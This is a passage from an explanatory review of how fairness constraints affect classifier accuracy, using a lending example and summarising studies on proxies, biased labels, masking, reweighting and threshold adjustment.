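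$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta(x) - 1| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{decision changes}\}\,\big]$$

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants and must reject 10 whom it would otherwise approve. If each of the 10 has a 55% chance of repaying, accuracy falls by 1 point on average. If each has a 90% chance, it falls by 8 points. Closing a gap between groups therefore loses little accuracy when many people are near the cutoff and their group membership determines which side they fall on.

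When the protected attribute is unavailable at decision time, the best rule approves someone if

$$\eta(x) - \lambda\,\big(g(x) - k\big) > 0.5$$

where $g(x)$ is the probability, judging from the features, that the person belongs to the advantaged group. The constant $k$ depends on the fairness measure, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the requirement is. If the features that predict repayment also reveal group membership, the correction works against the prediction, and the lender has to reverse decisions it was confident about. Cheap and expensive proxies differ for the same reason. If the lender knows each applicant's group, $g(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

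Lipton and colleagues' objection also applies to this rule, because it penalises anyone who resembles the advantaged group. A developer can implement the rule with two logistic regressions, one for the label and one for the group, and change $\lambda$ without retraining either. Menon and Williamson tried this on the German data, with age as the protected attribute, and found it generally competitive with an earlier method that builds the constraint into training.

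Roh, Lee and colleagues use a simpler measure in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023): the correlation between the label and the protected attribute. If the group sizes and the overall share of positive labels are fixed, this correlation is proportional to the difference in base rates, and a higher correlation worsens the trade-off between accuracy and parity. They also point out that the correlation can change after training. In their simulation, classifiers that had the best trade-off on highly correlated data were no longer the best when the correlation fell. A lender that trains on old records may therefore lose accuracy to correct a difference that has since shrunk.

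No similar bound exists for the opportunity gap, because a perfect predictor has no opportunity gap. Its parity gap, by contrast, would be 20 points if the two groups had base rates of 0.7 and 0.5.

Real models are imperfect, so closing their opportunity gap can still lower accuracy. If a lender's data predict repayment well for men but poorly for women, it will reject a larger share of the women who would repay. To approve the same share of good payers in both groups, it has to accept women with lower estimated chances of repaying or turn away men with higher ones. Better data can reduce this loss, which comes from poor information, but cannot remove the conflict between parity and unequal base rates. Roh and colleagues found in experiments that a higher correlation between label and group worsened the trade-off for *equalised odds* too, which requires equal false positive rates as well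 as no opportunity gap.

### Correlated features or strict requirements

The strength of the proxies might seem to determine the loss, but one study suggests that it matters less than the strictness of the requirement. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, used Adult, records of 20,798 US law students, and a Dutch census dataset with 60,420 people. For each dataset, they:

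1. trained a generator to imitate the data and produced a million artificial records;
2. sorted the records into 256 cells of similar people, and counted the labels and groups in each cell;
3. calculated the most accurate classifier that met a chosen pair of fairness requirements;
4. searched for a way to move people between cells that would make the two groups' features look alike, while keeping the classifier fair and as accurate as possible.

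This design calculates the best classifier directly, so the results don't depend on a particular training method. The fairness requirements included parity, equalised odds, equal accuracy, and similar scores for similar people.

The difference between the groups' features ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely separate). Without the protected attribute, it started at 0.92 on Adult, 0.98 on the law data and 0.56 on the Dutch data. When the classifier had to satisfy parity and equal accuracy, step 4 removed all the difference on the first two datasets and nearly all of it on the third, and accuracy fell by 0.7, 2.6 and 2.5 points respectively. Most other combinations lost about 2 points or less, although two lost around 6 when the classifier had access to the attribute.

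Lazri and colleagues conclude that a fair classifier's accuracy depends less on how correlated the features are with the protected attribute than on how strictly fairness is enforced. However, these accuracy losses are relative to a classifier that is already fair, so they exclude whatever accuracy that classifier lost to become fair.

The small additional loss also follows almost directly from requiring exact parity. Suppose a fair classifier approves 60% of men and 60% of women. Moving everyone it approves into one cell and everyone else into another would leave every decision the same. The new features would reveal nothing about gender, because 60% of each group would be in the first cell. Removing the correlation would therefore lose no additional accuracy. When the requirement allows a small parity gap, removing all the correlation closes that gap too, which can lower accuracy.

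The study is good evidence that hiding the protected attribute need not lower accuracy much beyond what parity itself requires. It is weaker evidence about practical masks, because the transformation in step 4 relied on the labels and an existing fair classifier. A mask that only removes correlated features uses neither, so it is likely to discard more useful information.

In the same study, access to the attribute mattered much more on some datasets than on others. Requiring both equal accuracy and equal false positive rates lowered accuracy more when the classifier had no access to the attribute, by 3 extra points on Adult and 10 on the law data. The two datasets' features were about equally correlated with the attribute, so correlation alone can't explain the difference.

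### When the measured loss misleads

All these losses are calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of each would repay. The labels come from loan officers, who wrongly judged 20 of the 60 women who would repay to be bad risks. One model reproduces the officers' judgements, and another correctly predicts who would repay.

| Model | Accuracy on the officers' labels | True accuracy | Parity gap |
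|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the officers' judgements | 100% | 90% | 20 |
| Predicts actual repayment | 90% | 100% | 0 |

The fairer model is 10 points less accurate when judged by the officers' labels, but it is actually 10 points more accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that this problem affects much of the literature, because researchers evaluate their methods against the same biased labels the methods are designed to correct. They added increasing amounts of bias to data and found that fairness can often improve accuracy once the evaluation accounts for the bias. According to a NeurIPS (2019) review, all the paper's experiments used synthetic data.

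*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, includes a real dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels for the same people. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when scored on those labels, but when they were scored on the unbiased labels, fairer models were more accurate. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones, so the usual comparison can favour the wrong method. This is strong evidence that the problem is real, but it comes from one dataset, and few datasets have a second set of labels.

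Fairness doesn't always improve true accuracy, though. If the true base rates differ, the lower bound applies to the true labels as well. The remedy also depends on the kind of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) found that reweighting the training cases corrected *selection bias* but not label bias. Selection bias means that the sample is unrepresentative, for example because a bank's records leave out many women who repaid.

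A weak baseline instead makes it look as if fairness causes no loss of accuracy, as in the graph benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt also found, on tabular data, that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary models of the same type. They suggest computing time as one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train.

*Unprocessing* means taking the scores of a model trained to be fair and choosing the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the model could have been without a fairness requirement. If the unprocessed model is more accurate than the baseline, the fairness method's apparent advantage came at least partly from better scores rather than a better way of making decisions fair.

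### Masking among the alternatives

Broad comparisons suggest that when the protected attribute is available, another method usually loses less accuracy than masking. Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods for tabular data on eight tasks with seven types of model, training each combination 50 times. On average, performance fell significantly in 53% of cases and fairness improved significantly in only 46%. Both got worse in 25%. Of the fairness measures, the parity gap improved significantly most often, in 59% of cases.

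The next table shows the average rank of six methods (lower is better). Feldman and colleagues' repair method and learned fair representations are the most similar to masking, because both are designed to remove information about the protected attribute from the model's inputs.

| Method | What it changes | Rank for accuracy | Rank for parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairway* | removes ambiguous training cases and tunes the model | 2 | 10 |
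| Repair by Feldman and colleagues | distribution of each column | 3 | 8 |
| Reweighting | weights of training cases | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarial training | training objective | 5 | 10 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | final decisions | 9 | 6 |
| Learned fair representations | all the inputs | 14 | 2 |

Repair preserved accuracy well but did only moderately well on parity. Learned representations, which hide the attribute more thoroughly, improved fairness in 71% of cases, the most of any method, but caused a large drop in performance in 89%. Reweighting, which changes no features or labels, had the best balance of utility and fairness. In 77% of cases, it either improved both or did better than replacing random predictions with the most common label, but it made both worse in 12%. These results were measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, reweighting may look better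 than it is.

Cruz and Hardt make a stronger case for adjusting thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on five large US census tasks and a survey of medical spending, with race as the protected attribute. On each dataset, they tried 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or false positive rate.

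On each dataset, the model with the most accurate scores after unprocessing matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness tested, within the margin of error. This model was selected without considering fairness, then given a separate threshold for each group to reach each level. Methods that transform the inputs, including linear decorrelation, had poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

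The model with the most accurate scores on two of the five census tasks had been trained on decorrelated data, so removing the linear correlation evidently did little harm to the scores there. The model's poor trade-off probably arose because its decisions were still unfair, which separate thresholds could correct.

Threshold adjustment did much worse in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, where its accuracy rank was only 9. But the version they tested changes some of the model's final yes-or-no decisions at random instead of moving a threshold on its scores. It also aims for exact equality, while most of the other methods aim only for approximate equality. Cruz and Hardt show that exact equality can require a lender to decide some cases at random, whereas allowing a gap of 5 points removed this need in their example. Comparing methods at the same level of fairness is therefore a better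 test of which one loses less accuracy.

The number of groups also affects the size of the gap to be corrected. On the census income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups but only 16 between White and Black people. On two other tasks, restricting the data to these two groups left a gap below 1 point without any fairness method. A method tested only on such data could appear to achieve fairness without losing accuracy.

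A lender that can't use the protected attribute at decision time might reasonably accept a larger loss of accuracy and choose a mask that needs the attribute only in training. Cruz and Hardt also tested only tabular data, and their result depends on scores being close to the best possible. It is less certain that the scores of a GNN trained on a small graph are that good. A direct test would take the scores of an unmodified GNN, set a separate threshold for each group, and compare the resulting accuracy with FairVGNN's at the same parity gap and approval rate.
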